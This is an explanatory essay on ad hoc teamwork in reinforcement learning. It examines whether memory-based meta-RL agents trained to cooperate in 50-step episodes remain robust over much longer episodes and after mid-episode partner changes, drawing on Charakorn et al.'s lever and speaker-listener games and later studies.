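# Do agents that learned to cooperate in short episodes keep cooperating in much longer ones?

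## How an agent learns to cooperate within one episode, and what "robust" can mean

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without agreeing on anything in advance. One approach trains the agent with many different partners, in short episodes of fixed length, until it can work out a new partner's habits within a single episode. Shared tasks outside the laboratory rarely have a fixed length, so it matters whether the agent keeps cooperating in episodes much longer than those it trained on. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) reports the one direct test, in which agents trained in 50-step episodes were run for 500 steps.

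### Reinforcement learning and the unknown partner

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. All this happens in episodes. The environment starts from an initial state, runs for some number of steps (the horizon) and then starts again. Learning this way is slow. An agent that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions even for a toy task such as finding one goal position on a flat plane, according to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023).

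When a second player is involved, the result of an action also depends on what the partner does, so an agent that trains with one partner learns that partner's habits along with the task. Charakorn and colleagues measured how poorly this learning transfers to other partners. One of their games is fully cooperative, so both players receive the same reward. In each of 50 steps, both get a point if they choose the same one of five levers. Pairs that had trained together averaged 48.75 points. The same agents averaged 13.80 when paired with partners from separate training runs, close to the 10 points expected from random play.

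*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) turned this into a research challenge. It gives the example of a group of strangers in a foreign park who see a cyclist fall. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not share a language. The challenge is to build a single agent that works well with teammates like these. To compare two candidate agents, the paper proposes taking a team that is good enough at the task, removing one member at random, and recording the team's score with each candidate in that member's place. The better ad hoc teammate is the candidate with the higher total score over many tasks and teams.

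Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, reduce ad hoc teamwork to three assumptions: the agent cannot coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it does not control their policies, and everyone shares a common objective, though some may also have private aims that do not conflict with it. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the teammates have mostly been simple hand-written rules or policies with frozen weights, so the agent has to do all the adjusting. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the problem to language models, which have to adjust to one another in ordinary language.

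### Learning that happens in memory

Many earlier ad hoc agents kept a list of partner types and updated the probability of each type as they watched the partner act. Memory-based meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) does not use such a list. Its two founding papers, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), both study agents working alone. Both use a recurrent network, which summarizes the episode so far in a set of numbers, the recurrent state, that it passes from each step to the next. At every step, the network also receives its own previous action and the reward that followed.

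Learning then happens at two speeds. During training, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the weights slowly, over thousands of episodes with varying tasks. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so only the network's recurrent state changes, and the agent has to store there whatever it learns about a new task. The state returns to its initial value at the start of each episode, so the agent begins with no knowledge of the particular task.

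In the simplest experiment by Wang and colleagues, a network chose between two slot-machine arms that paid out with unknown probabilities. It trained on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, with new probabilities each time, and then played 300 new episodes with its weights fixed. It lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. (These results average the best five of 100 training configurations.) When the researchers cut off the reward input, performance fell to chance. The agent therefore had to work out the better arm from the rewards in every episode, because the answer was not stored in its weights.

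Charakorn and colleagues varied the agent's partners instead of its tasks. They paired the agent with a partner from a pool of 60 in each training episode, and with one of 60 unseen partners in each test episode. They reset the agent's recurrent state to zero at the start of every episode. In zero-shot coordination, a related line of work, the agent is instead not allowed to adapt during the encounter, so it has to rely on a policy that suits most partners from the start.

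Much of the recent work of this kind is called in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places it in the same family and traces it to the two 2016 papers. This work often replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, which rereads a stored record of past steps.

### The horizon inside the objective

Training pushes the agent towards whatever maximises a certain formula, and the length of the episode is in the formula. For the two-player games of Charakorn and colleagues it is, in slightly simplified notation,

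$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, p for a partner drawn from the training distribution 𝒫, r_t for the reward that both players receive at step t, and H for the horizon. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the weights that earn the most reward between step 0 and step H, on average over partners.

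The experimenter chooses the horizon H. Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually (at γ = 0.99, a reward at step 50 still counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one), but rewards after step H don't count at all. Two policies that behave alike up to step H are therefore equally good by this formula, even if they behave very differently afterwards.

There is some evidence that an episode's cut-off affects how an agent behaves before reaching it. Duan and colleagues let an agent play n short rounds of the same unfamiliar task, kept its recurrent state from round to round, and trained it to maximise total reward over all n. (They call a round an "episode" and the series a "trial", but memory resets only between series, so a series is one episode in the sense used above.) With n = 10 the agent earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. With n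 = 100 it earned 1,913.7, compared with 1,973.9. They think the agent did better at small n because it stopped exploring sooner and used what it had learned, since ten rounds are too few to learn the task properly. They suggest it did worse at large n because the longer problem is harder to train on.

In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) note that the field generally assumes one horizon for all tasks in a training distribution, and they do the same while granting that nothing requires it. Under this convention, tests of generalisation change the task or the partner but not the episode length. Hoppmann and Scholz include the horizon in their definition of a task, so an episode ten times longer than any in training lies outside the training distribution even if every partner in it is familiar. That is a reason for caution, because Moeini and colleagues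 report that early memory-based agents did well only on tasks similar to those they had trained on.

### Time limits and natural ends

An episode can end because the task is over, as when the team reaches its goal or the robot falls over, or because the experimenter has set a time limit, which stops the run after a fixed number of steps whatever the state of the task. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that has separate signals for the two, "termination" and "truncation", and gives the example of a car race. If the race really ends after a certain number of laps, a driver may cross the line on a path that would have hit a wall a moment later, but the same driving is a mistake if the experimenter only stopped the run there. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) draws the same distinction between tasks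 that are limited by nature and tasks that experimenters cut short for training.

Cooperation in the world often has no known time limit and no clear signal of when it ends. One reason, which Charakorn and colleagues give for unseen partners in particular, is that some partners are slower than others. Suppose a job consists of 40 items and each needs a contribution from both sides. The job lasts 40 steps with a partner who takes one step per item, and 200 steps with a partner who takes five. The agent cannot know the length in advance because it doesn't yet know its partner's pace. If it trained on episodes of 50 steps, it finishes the job with the faster partner within that length, but with the slower partner it spends three quarters of the job past the episode length it trained on.

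Stone and colleagues expected robots and software agents to stay in use after their behaviour could no longer be easily changed, and they listed the time horizon among the features that distinguish teamwork problems. But in their theoretical example, an informed player teaches an ignorant one which arms of a slot machine pay best, and the teacher knows how many rounds remain. They left open the case where the teacher does not know.

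Training set-ups can provide similar help. Duan and colleagues' agent receives a flag at the end of every round. Wang and colleagues' slot-machine agent receives the number of the current pull, which never exceeded 100 during training in the experiment with two independent arms. In a job of unknown length, the flag might never come, and the pull number would exceed the values used in training.

### Four meanings of "robust"

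Suppose researchers train an agent in 50-step episodes, run it for 500 steps, and report that it was robust. They could mean that its reward per step did not fall, that it got as close to the best possible reward as the extra time allowed, that it could still adapt to a late change, or that it recognised when the task was over. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own measurement.

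A fall in per-step reward is the easiest to check for, provided the researchers plot reward against time step, averaged over many episodes and partners. Total reward is not enough to detect it. An agent that earns 0.9 per step for 250 steps and 0.5 for the next 250 collects 225 + 125 = 350, the same as an agent that earns a steady 0.7 for all 500 steps, even though the first agent's per-step reward fell by nearly half.

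Dividing the total by the number of steps does not help, and it introduces another error. An agent that has to adapt earns little at first. Suppose it earns nothing for 20 steps and 0.8 per step after that. Over 50 steps, its average is 0.48. If it runs for 500 steps and its reward drops to 0.6 per step after step 50, its average rises to 0.59, but only because the poor start weighs less. A fair comparison is between the last steps of the training horizon and windows of the same size much later in the run.

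The reward curve also has to be flat at a good level. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested transformer-based agents in a cooking game, for 100 rounds of 100 steps with each unseen partner. The curves were flat nearly everywhere because the agents hardly adapted. Their "adaptation gain", the return in the last 20 rounds minus the return in the first 20, showed almost no improvement. In familiar kitchens, the paper's two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4, and random play averaged 7.4. With the most self-sufficient partners, random play earned between 35 and 40 in four of the six kitchens, since the partner did the cooking. An agent that played at random with such a partner would pass a test of steady reward of any length. A claim of robustness therefore first requires evidence that the agent adapted and that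 it beat a player who contributes nothing.

Getting close to the best possible reward is more demanding. An agent can hold a steady 0.7 indefinitely while 1.0 was there to be had. The usual measure of the shortfall is cumulative regret, which Wang and colleagues define for their slot machines as

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where μ* is the expected reward of the best arm and μ with subscript a_t that of the arm the agent chose at step t. For the steady 0.7 agent regret grows by 0.3 at every step, to 15 after 50 steps and 150 after 500. If an agent goes on improving until it finds the best action, its regret curve levels off.

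When training episodes are short, staying at the steady 0.7 can be the best choice. Suppose an agent has found a way of working that earns 0.7 per step, and could find one that earns 1.0 by searching for 20 steps, during which it earns nothing. With 50 steps left, searching earns 30 points and staying put earns 35. With 500 steps left, searching earns 480 and staying put earns 350. An agent that learned perfectly from 50-step episodes will not search. Over 500 steps its reward per step will never drop, but it will earn over a quarter less than it could have. Detecting this shortfall requires knowing the best possible reward. This is known in the lever game, where a player who knew its partner's pattern would score on every step. For most richer tasks, researchers have to use a strong reference player instead.

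Adapting to a change late in an episode is a separate ability, which a long run with one unchanging partner does not test. Mirsky and colleagues list adapting to changes as one of the four subtasks of ad hoc teamwork, and they note that methods based on partner types typically assume the type stays fixed. That assumption causes more trouble the longer the episode runs. Suppose an ideal observer starts at even odds between two types of partner, and each observation favours the true type by two to one. After 50 observations the odds are 2⁵⁰ to 1, and if the partner then changes type, it takes 50 contrary observations to get back to even. After 500 observations it takes 500. Letting old beliefs decay towards their starting values can help, as can running a separate detector for changes. A recurrent network need not behave like this observer, since its state has a fixed size and may lose old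 evidence anyway, so its adaptation has to be measured. One can do this by changing the partner at a chosen step, counting the steps until per-step reward recovers, and comparing an early change with a late one.

An agent's reward may not depend on whether it recognises that a task is over. In the usual formalism, as Towers and colleagues describe it, a finished task stays in a final state that gives zero reward from then on, so an agent that stops and an agent that keeps acting receive the same reward. In ordinary training, the environment also ends the episode, so the agent has no action for stopping and cannot learn when to use one. Experimenters can penalise delay, as Duan and colleagues did by subtracting 0.04 from their maze agent's reward at each step. This teaches the agent to reach the target quickly, but the environment still signals its arrival. To measure recognition, researchers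 would have to give the agent a way to declare the task finished, determine independently when it was finished, and count how many steps early or late the declaration came. They could not do this with the lever game, because its players could go on pulling levers forever and neither has a way to stop.

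## The direct test: trained on 50 steps, run for 500

The agents kept cooperating in Charakorn and colleagues' long test, but the test was an easy one. It used two very small cooperative games, so the rules alone are enough to work out what a good player would score in 50 steps and in 500. By that measure, the longer episode requires very little that the shorter one did not.

### Two small games

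In the lever game, the partner is a script that pulls the five levers in a fixed order, one per step, and repeats that order until the episode ends. There are 5! = 120 possible orders, so there are 120 possible partners. Both players get a point whenever they pull the same lever. The agent observes only the time step. It never sees which lever its partner pulled, so it has to work out the order from whether its own pulls earn points.

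The speaker-listener game has five landmarks instead of levers. At each step, one landmark is picked at random as the target. The speaker sees the target and sends one of five signals, then the listener chooses a landmark. Both score a point if the listener chooses the target. The agent plays the listener, and the speaker is again a script, with a fixed code that assigns a different signal to each landmark. There are 120 possible codes, and the agent has to learn which one its partner uses. In the lever game, the time step determines the partner's next move, but here any of the five signals can come at any step, so the agent has to remember what each one means.

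In each game, the 60 training partners and 60 unseen partners make up all 120 scripts. Charakorn and colleagues gave the agent a network with two layers of 64 gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common design that learns how much of its old state to keep at each step. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small increments, and repeated the training five times from different random starting points.

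The unseen partners were new only in the order they pulled the same five levers or sent the same five signals. An agent that has learned that its partner repeats some order of five already knows everything the training and unseen partners have in common.

### Why the agent needs to see its reward

All four variants of the network received the game's observation. One received nothing else, one also received the agent's previous action, one the previous reward, and one both. The variant with both did best. With unseen partners, it averaged 35.03 and 34.94 points out of 50 in the two games, where random play would earn 10. The variants that did not receive the reward could not cooperate with unseen partners.

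An earlier account gives the scores of all four variants. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agents Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a two-page conference abstract, used a slightly different lever game in which each partner repeats a pattern of three levers. These are the averages over ten unseen partners and five training runs:

| Inputs besides the observation | Points out of 50 |
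|---|---|
| Previous action and previous reward | 36.17 |
| Previous reward only | 23.64 |
| Previous action only | 7.82 |
| Neither | 6.97 |

The reward matters because nothing else in the lever game shows whether the agent matched its partner, so a network without this input has nothing to adapt to. The previous action also matters. A policy of this kind usually gives a probability for each lever, and the program then draws one at random. Unless the network receives the result of the draw, its inputs may show that the last pull scored but not which lever was pulled.

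The two variants without the reward scored below random play, which is odd. The abstract doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is how the partners were divided. Of the 120 five-lever orders, 24 begin with lever 1. If 15 of these happen to fall among the 60 training partners, only 9 are left among the 60 unseen ones. An agent that cannot adapt does best in training by always pulling the lever that is too common there, and that lever is then too rare in the test. At these proportions, the agent would earn 12.5 points per 50 steps in training and 7.5 with unseen partners.

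The best variant's average also hides some spread. In the three-lever game it earned between 31.61 and 41.69 points, depending on the partner.

### What a good player would score

Comparing the paper's scores with random play or a perfect 50 is not very informative for an agent that has to learn its partner's order first. The calculations below are not in the paper. They use only the rules of the games and assume that every partner is equally likely.

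Take a rather simple-minded plan for the lever game. The agent picks any order of the five levers and plays it for one cycle of five steps. In the next cycle it plays the same order moved along by one place, and it goes on like this for four cycles. By then it has tried four different levers at each place in the cycle. Either one of them scored or the fifth must be the right one, so after 20 steps the agent knows the order of any partner. Each of those 20 pulls had a one-in-five chance of scoring, which makes 4 points on average, and every later pull scores:

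$$4 + 30 = 34 \text{ points in 50 steps}, \qquad 4 + 480 = 484 \text{ points in 500 steps}$$

This plan wastes points because the agent keeps experimenting at places where it has already found the right lever. If it instead stuck with a lever as soon as that lever scored, it would miss 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times at each place, all equally likely. On average, it would miss twice per place and 10 times in all, for 40 points in 50 steps.

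The agent can do better still by using the fact that no lever occurs twice in the order. The lever game then closely resembles a puzzle that Kutin, Smithline and Vatter analyse in *Permutation Wordle* (2026). A guesser has to find a hidden ordering and learns after each guess which positions are correct. Their strategy keeps correct entries in place and moves each of the others along to the next unsolved position. They prove that no strategy solves more of the possible orderings within any given number of guesses. With five items, their strategy needs three guesses on average and never more than five.

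One guess corresponds to one cycle in the lever game. Of the 120 partners, this strategy gets 1 completely right in the first cycle, 26 in the second, 66 in the third, 26 in the fourth and 1 in the fifth, with an average of 7.5 misses per partner. A player could do slightly better, because the lever game reveals the result after every pull, while the puzzle reveals results only at the end of each guess.

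| Plan in the lever game | Expected misses | Points in 50 steps | Points in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment for four cycles, then play the known order | 16 | 34 | 484 |
| Keep each lever as soon as it scores | 10 | 40 | 490 |
| Keep what scores and rotate the rest | 7.5 | 42.5 | 492.5 |

The trained agents scored 35 points, so they missed about 15 times. That is barely better than the player who always experiments for 20 steps, and clearly worse than the one who keeps what works. The agents had learned to adapt, but they could have done better even within the original 50 steps.

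The result is similar in the speaker-listener game. Each signal has at most four wrong landmarks, so a listener that never repeats a guess it knows to be wrong makes at most 5 × 4 = 20 errors, however long the episode lasts, and about 10 on average. Signals arrive at random, but the chance that any of the five appears fewer than four times in 50 steps is below 3 per cent, so such a listener would rarely have anything left to learn after that.

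In all three plans for the lever game, the last possible miss comes at step 20. In steps 51 to 500, a good player has nothing left to learn and a good listener has almost nothing, so the extra 450 steps test whether the agent can retain what it knows.

Running the agents for 500 steps is not a hard test of whether they can remember things for longer than a 50-step training episode. In the lever game, an agent can follow the second plan in the table, which is to repeat the lever it pulled five steps ago if that lever scored, and otherwise pull the next one along. This works at any episode length with a memory of five steps, because each point confirms one piece of the pattern five steps before the agent needs it again. In the speaker-listener game, a given signal returns after five steps on average, and the longest wait for any signal in 500 steps is typically about 30. A listener that remembers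 only what happened the last time each signal came would do well, and it would hardly ever have to remember anything for longer than a training episode.

### The 500-step run

To cover the case of the slower partner described earlier, Charakorn and colleagues took agents trained in 50-step episodes and let them play for 500 steps without resetting the recurrent state. They found that the agents stayed "stable". Their evidence is a plot of reward over the episode, and they give no average for the late steps in the text. In the conference abstract, they report runs of 500 steps for the lever game and 2,000 steps, or 40 times the training horizon, for the speaker-listener game. They again call the performance "stable throughout the entire trajectory".

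The networks kept playing well after step 50 in two games that make different demands on memory. They could have failed, because nothing in training rewarded good behaviour after step 50, and the numbers in a recurrent state can drift into ranges that training never produced. A curve of reward against time step is the right kind of evidence for this result.

However, a steady curve does not show how well the agents played, and we can't work that out from the 50-step score alone. An agent could reach 35 points by missing 15 times early on and never again, or by earning 3 points in the first 10 steps and then scoring on 80 per cent of the remaining 40. Both agents would look stable in a long run, but over 500 steps the first would earn 485 points and the second only 395. An average over the late steps would distinguish them and would have been useful to report.

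Charakorn and colleagues also lengthened the episode without including the slow partners that were supposed to make it longer. All the scripted partners act once per step. A slow partner would give the agent evidence less often. If it pulled a lever only every fifth step, for example, one cycle would take 25 steps, and a 50-step episode would contain just two. An agent could still be learning long after step 50, and it would have to remember each result for 25 steps instead of five.

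### Did the network see unfamiliar time steps?

In the lever game, the agent observes only the time step. How much the result is worth depends partly on the form in which the network received the time step, which neither the full paper nor the abstract specifies. Charakorn and colleagues' web page for the work links to both documents and a poster, but not to any code.

If the network received the plain step number, every value from 51 to 500 was larger than any in its training, and neural networks often behave erratically on inputs outside their training range. A stable curve would then be fairly impressive. Dividing the step number by the training horizon would not remove the problem, since the input would rise to 10 after never exceeding 1 in training. But if the network received only the position in the five-step cycle, the inputs after step 50 were the same five as before, and the only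 unfamiliar thing in the 500-step run would have been the network's recurrent state.

The test is much weaker under the second possibility than under the first. This doubt applies less to the speaker-listener game, because its listener acts on the same five signals at step 2,000 as at step 2. The 2,000-step run reported in the abstract is therefore probably cleaner evidence than the better-known 500-step run.

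### What the games leave out

Some features of the two games make long episodes easier than in most shared tasks, and the most important is probably the reward at every step. If an agent lost track of its partner's order at step 300, its points would drop at once, and it could find the order again within about 20 steps. A stable average could therefore include a few lapses and recoveries. In many real tasks, the reward comes only at the end or after a long stretch of joint work, so an agent that lost track of its partner would get no such warning.

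The partners also never react. If the agent pulls the wrong lever, it loses one point and the partner carries on as before. Suppose an agent slips once in every 100 steps. Over 500 steps with a scripted partner, this costs five points. But suppose each slip led the partner to switch to a new order, and the agent needed another 15 misses to learn it. The same five slips could then cost up to 80 points. A typical 50-step episode would contain one slip at most, so training and testing at that length would reveal much less of the problem. (Charakorn and colleagues did also change the partner during some episodes, but on a fixed schedule that had nothing to do with the agent's play.)

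The players' actions also don't change the situation they are in. The agent has the same five levers at step 400 as at step 4. In a kitchen or a warehouse, mistakes leave things lying about, supplies run down, and a long episode can reach situations that never arise in a short one. An agent might remember its partner perfectly and still fail there. This kind of failure can't occur in either game, and neither game has a natural end that the agent could miss or anticipate.

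### Few partners, similar partners and learned partners

The agents' stability over time also depends on whether they first adapted to their partner, which in turn depended on the choice of training partners. In their abstract, Charakorn and colleagues compare training pools of 5, 10, 15 and 20 partners, and agents from larger pools cooperated better with unseen partners.

A plausible explanation is that a small pool allows a shortcut. If there are only five partners, an agent can memorise all five orders, use the first few pulls to identify its partner, and then play that partner's order from memory. This works perfectly in training but fails with a sixth partner whose order the agent has not memorised. With more partners, memorising becomes harder and a general method of finding the order becomes more useful. The paper does not show that this happened inside the networks.

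The choice of partners mattered as well as their number. In another test, Charakorn and colleagues drew the training partners from one part of the range of possible behaviour, so some orders and codes came up often and others never did. The agents' scores with unseen partners fell markedly in both games, but their training scores did not fall, so the training scores alone would not have shown the problem.

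Partners that were themselves learning agents caused a larger problem. In the lever game, agents that had learned in pairs did little better than random play when matched with partners from other training runs. In the speaker-listener game, listeners matched with speakers they had not trained with did somewhat better, scoring about 25.5 points (25.50 in the text, 25.63 in the table), which is still only about half of the possible score.

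A long run would not detect any of this, because a pair that trained together might well earn nearly the maximum score for 500 steps with no decline. The 500-step result therefore applies to agents that trained with many scripted partners and then met others of the same family. It is not evidence about agents that learned from a narrow group, or about partners that learned their habits.

### What later work has added

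No later paper seems to have repeated the 500-step test, with these games or others. The nearest extension is a test of AdA, a DeepMind agent that acts in a simulated three-dimensional world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) gave AdA several rounds of the same unfamiliar task and kept its memory between rounds. Each round lasted 75 to 300 steps. Training episodes had one to six rounds and test episodes had up to 13, so the longest test episodes were a little over twice as long as the longest in training.

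One version of AdA spent half of its training on two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal. It adapted on almost 90 per cent of 1,000 new test tasks. On one task, two copies of the agent had to pass objects over a wall, and they divided the work more efficiently when they had more rounds. This is a far richer form of cooperation than pulling the same lever. The agent could also still adapt in episodes somewhat longer than those in training.

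But AdA had help that an agent in a job of unknown length would lack. At every step it received the number of rounds remaining (or a signal that there were more than five) and the time until the final round, so it could plan its experiments around a known end. Its partner in these tests was either a copy of itself or a player that acted at random, so the tests did not include competent strangers with habits of their own. Bauer and colleagues also scored only the last round of each episode, which shows whether extra rounds led to better play in the end, but not whether the reward held steady along the way.

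In a further experiment, with AdA playing alone, Bauer and colleagues looked for the point at which additional rounds stopped helping. Agents trained on up to six rounds did not keep adapting past 13. When the researchers raised the training maximum to 24 rounds and lengthened the memory to match, the agents improved over much longer episodes, including some of more than half an hour. Lengthening the memory without lengthening the training episodes did not help. The lever game could not have revealed such a limit, because a good player has learned everything by step 20.

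Another line of work asks whether agents adapt to unseen partners at all in a harder game. The cooking agents that Jing and colleagues tested hardly did, as described earlier, and the obvious remedies made little difference. Jing and colleagues lengthened the record of past steps that the agents could consult from 250 to 2,000, without a consistent gain. Extending it to 10,000 helped in some settings but did not change the overall picture. They also gave one method a GRU memory like that of Charakorn's agents. Its average score rose from 5.5 to 6.0 in one kitchen and from −7.9 to −6.5 in another, where an agent acting at random scored zero. (The game deducts points for wrong deliveries.)

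The difference from the 2021 result may lie partly in the partners. Jing and colleagues trained their agents with partners that had learned their behaviour and tested them with partners that followed hand-written rules, whereas Charakorn and colleagues drew both groups from the same 120 scripts. This can't fully explain the difference, because Jing and colleagues saw the same basic failure with new partners of the training kind. Jing and colleagues' agents also learned from recorded games rather than their own trial and error. Whatever the cause, these agents never adapt to their partners, so testing them in longer episodes can't yet show whether adaptation lasts.

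A method closer to the 2021 one has worked in the cooking game. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, also trained a GRU network with PPO and a varied group of partners, using an earlier version of the game and episodes of 600 steps. The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. With partners who had new combinations of speeds, the agent outperformed both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with a single partner.

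Mon-Williams and colleagues then used a simple statistical model to predict the partner's speed from the agent's recurrent state. The predictions were no better than chance at the start of an episode but became more accurate as it went on, so the state was accumulating information about the partner. Accuracy rose much less for agents that had no control over the partner's job and therefore had less use for the information.

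These partners do differ in pace, which is the situation Charakorn and colleagues had in mind when they lengthened their episodes. But every episode here lasts 600 steps, so a slow partner means fewer soups. The experiments vary the partner and the kitchen but not the length of the episode.

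## Does the agent still adapt late in a long episode?

The partner is more likely to change during a longer episode. A person may get tired, a robot's battery may run low, or someone else may take over the shift. The 500-step test kept the same partner throughout, so an agent could have learned its partner's order of levers in the first 20 steps, lost all ability to learn, and still earned a perfect reward for the other 480.

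### Replacing the partner mid-episode

In a second test, Charakorn and colleagues took agents that had trained with one partner per episode and replaced the partner several times within one long episode, without resetting the recurrent state. In the lever game, a new partner arrived every 50 steps. In the speaker-listener game, where the agents need much longer to adapt, partners stayed alternately for 50 and 200 steps.

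The agents adapted to later partners in both games, although they had never met a replacement in training. They adapted to the later partners much more slowly than to the first in the speaker-listener game, but not in the lever game. The evidence is again a plot of reward over time, and the text gives no figure for how many extra steps the later adaptations took.

Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the slowdown comes from how training episodes begin. Each one started with a new partner and a recurrent state of zeros, so the network may have learned to treat that state as the sign of a new partner. In a long episode, the state is all zeros only at the start. When the second partner arrives, the state still holds information about the first, and the network gets no sign that it should start again.

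This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. One could set the state to zero when the partner switches and see whether the agent learns the second partner as quickly as the first. If it did, there would still be two possible explanations, because a reset both restores the sign and removes the old information. Starting a fresh episode from small random numbers instead of zeros would help separate them, because the agent would have neither the sign nor the old information.

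Unclear evidence probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Scripted speakers never deviate from their code, so once a listener knows the code, a single wrong guess proves that the speaker has changed. Two codes agree on about one signal in five, so the first wrong guess will usually come within a step or two of the change. A player who knew that partners could change would start learning again almost at once, but the trained agents had no reason to expect a change because their partners never changed during training.

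The reason the lever game showed no slowdown is less clear, and Charakorn and colleagues don't offer one. It may be that the game needs so little memory. The rule described earlier looks back only five steps and works just as well with a new partner. The agent could also have detected the switch from the time step, its only observation in this game, if the count restarted with each new partner. The paper doesn't say whether it did.

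By the time the agents met the later partners, they had already had other partners and were further past the 50 steps they had trained on. Either could have slowed their adaptation. To separate the two effects, one could compare switching from the first partner at step 50 with switching at step 500.

### An agent trained to expect one change

In half of the 600-step training episodes, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the agent's partner once, at a random step between 180 and 420. The agent again decided whether its partner prepared ingredients or served soup.

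In the test, the partner's strengths always reversed at step 300. A partner who had been quick with ingredients and slow at serving became slow with ingredients and quick at serving, so the agent had to notice and swap the jobs. It did so in all three kitchens. On average, it had its partner spend most of the first half on ingredients and most of the second half on serving, and soup production recovered after the change. The agent's recurrent states in the second half also came to resemble those from episodes in which the partner had the new strengths throughout.

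The agent clearly adapted mid-episode, but it is hard to say how fast because the paper gives no recovery time. The rate of soup production at each step is estimated from the 25 steps before and after it, which blurs faster changes. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained five agents per kitchen and kept the one with the highest return, so the results describe good training runs rather than typical ones. They report no results on the same test for an agent trained without changes, so we can't tell how much training with changes helped.

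More importantly for long episodes, step 300 is in the middle of the range in which partners changed during training, so the experiment tests a late change only within the training horizon. Training may also have taught the agent something unhelpful for longer episodes, because no training episode had a second change or a change after step 420. An agent that learned perfectly from these episodes would stop watching for changes after the first one or after step 420, whichever came first. In a 6,000-step episode, it could then miss every change but the first.

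### When a model of the partner forms

To adapt like this, the agent has to keep some information about its partner's abilities, although training rewarded it only for soup. Mon-Williams and colleagues found such information using linear probes, the statistical models described earlier. They applied the probes to three kinds of agent, each playing with 46 partners in five kitchens.

The probes were much less accurate for the agents that had no control over the partner's job. These agents had also trained with varied partners, yet their states held less information about the partner than those of agents that had trained with only one partner.

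Some of the information about the partner that the probes read may be a by-product of tracking the task. An agent that tracks how the cooking is going will store different numbers with a fast partner than with a slow one, even if it never uses the difference. This could explain why the probes found any such information in agents trained with one partner. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the agent has a model of its partner in any strong sense. The agents with varied training also more often gave their partners the job that suited them, which is better evidence.

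Direct control over the partner is probably not essential, though. In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained "blind" agents that could observe only their own position, their direction and what they were holding. The partners only prepared ingredients, and some did so reliably and others almost at random. With new partners, the blind agents delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. A blind agent can use what it learns about its partner by doing more of the work itself. Adaptation seems to depend on whether the agent would act differently if it knew its partner better.

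If an agent's best action in training rarely depended on its partner, its memory may hold little information about the partner to update if the partner changes late in an episode. The probe experiments used partners who stayed the same, so they don't show how quickly the stored information changes after the partner does.

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) instead built the partner model explicitly. It trained a recurrent network to identify which of several known teams the agent had joined, and the agent then used a policy suited to that team. The team also stayed the same for the whole trial.

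### Detecting the change and resetting the memory

If old information gets in the way, the agent could discard it when the partner changes. Charakorn and colleagues propose doing this with a change-point detector, a separate algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in a series of observations. When it finds one, the program resets the agent's recurrent state to zero. The agent then starts with an empty memory and a new partner, as it did in training.

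The idea comes from Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*. In their game, two predators on a grid must catch the same prey, and one of them may change its target. The other estimates the probability of each possible target. Without a detector for such changes, it is slow to recognize a new target because it still counts old evidence. This delay can make the predators fail, because a predator that has started to capture one prey can't move again.

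Ravula and colleagues' detector represents recent history as an image. Each row is a possible target, each column is a time step, and the brightness shows how well the target explains the partner's move. One row stays bright until the partner switches targets, when the bright line jumps to another row. A neural network trained on such images detects the jump, and the agent discards all evidence from before it. This worked better than existing statistical detectors. However, the network detects a jump only once it reaches the middle of the image, so with a 20-step image it reports a change 10 steps late. A wider image improves accuracy but increases this delay. The method also needs a complete list of the partner's possible targets.

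A detector can make two kinds of mistake. If it raises a false alarm, the agent forgets a partner it knew well. If it misses a change, the agent keeps using the wrong model. In the lever game, Charakorn's agents missed about 15 times in 50 steps with a new partner, so an agent that has to learn the same order again after a false alarm loses around 15 points. An agent that sticks to an outdated order still scores about one time in five by luck, so it loses about 0.8 points per step. Roughly, then, the agent loses as many points from one false alarm as from noticing a real change 19 steps late.

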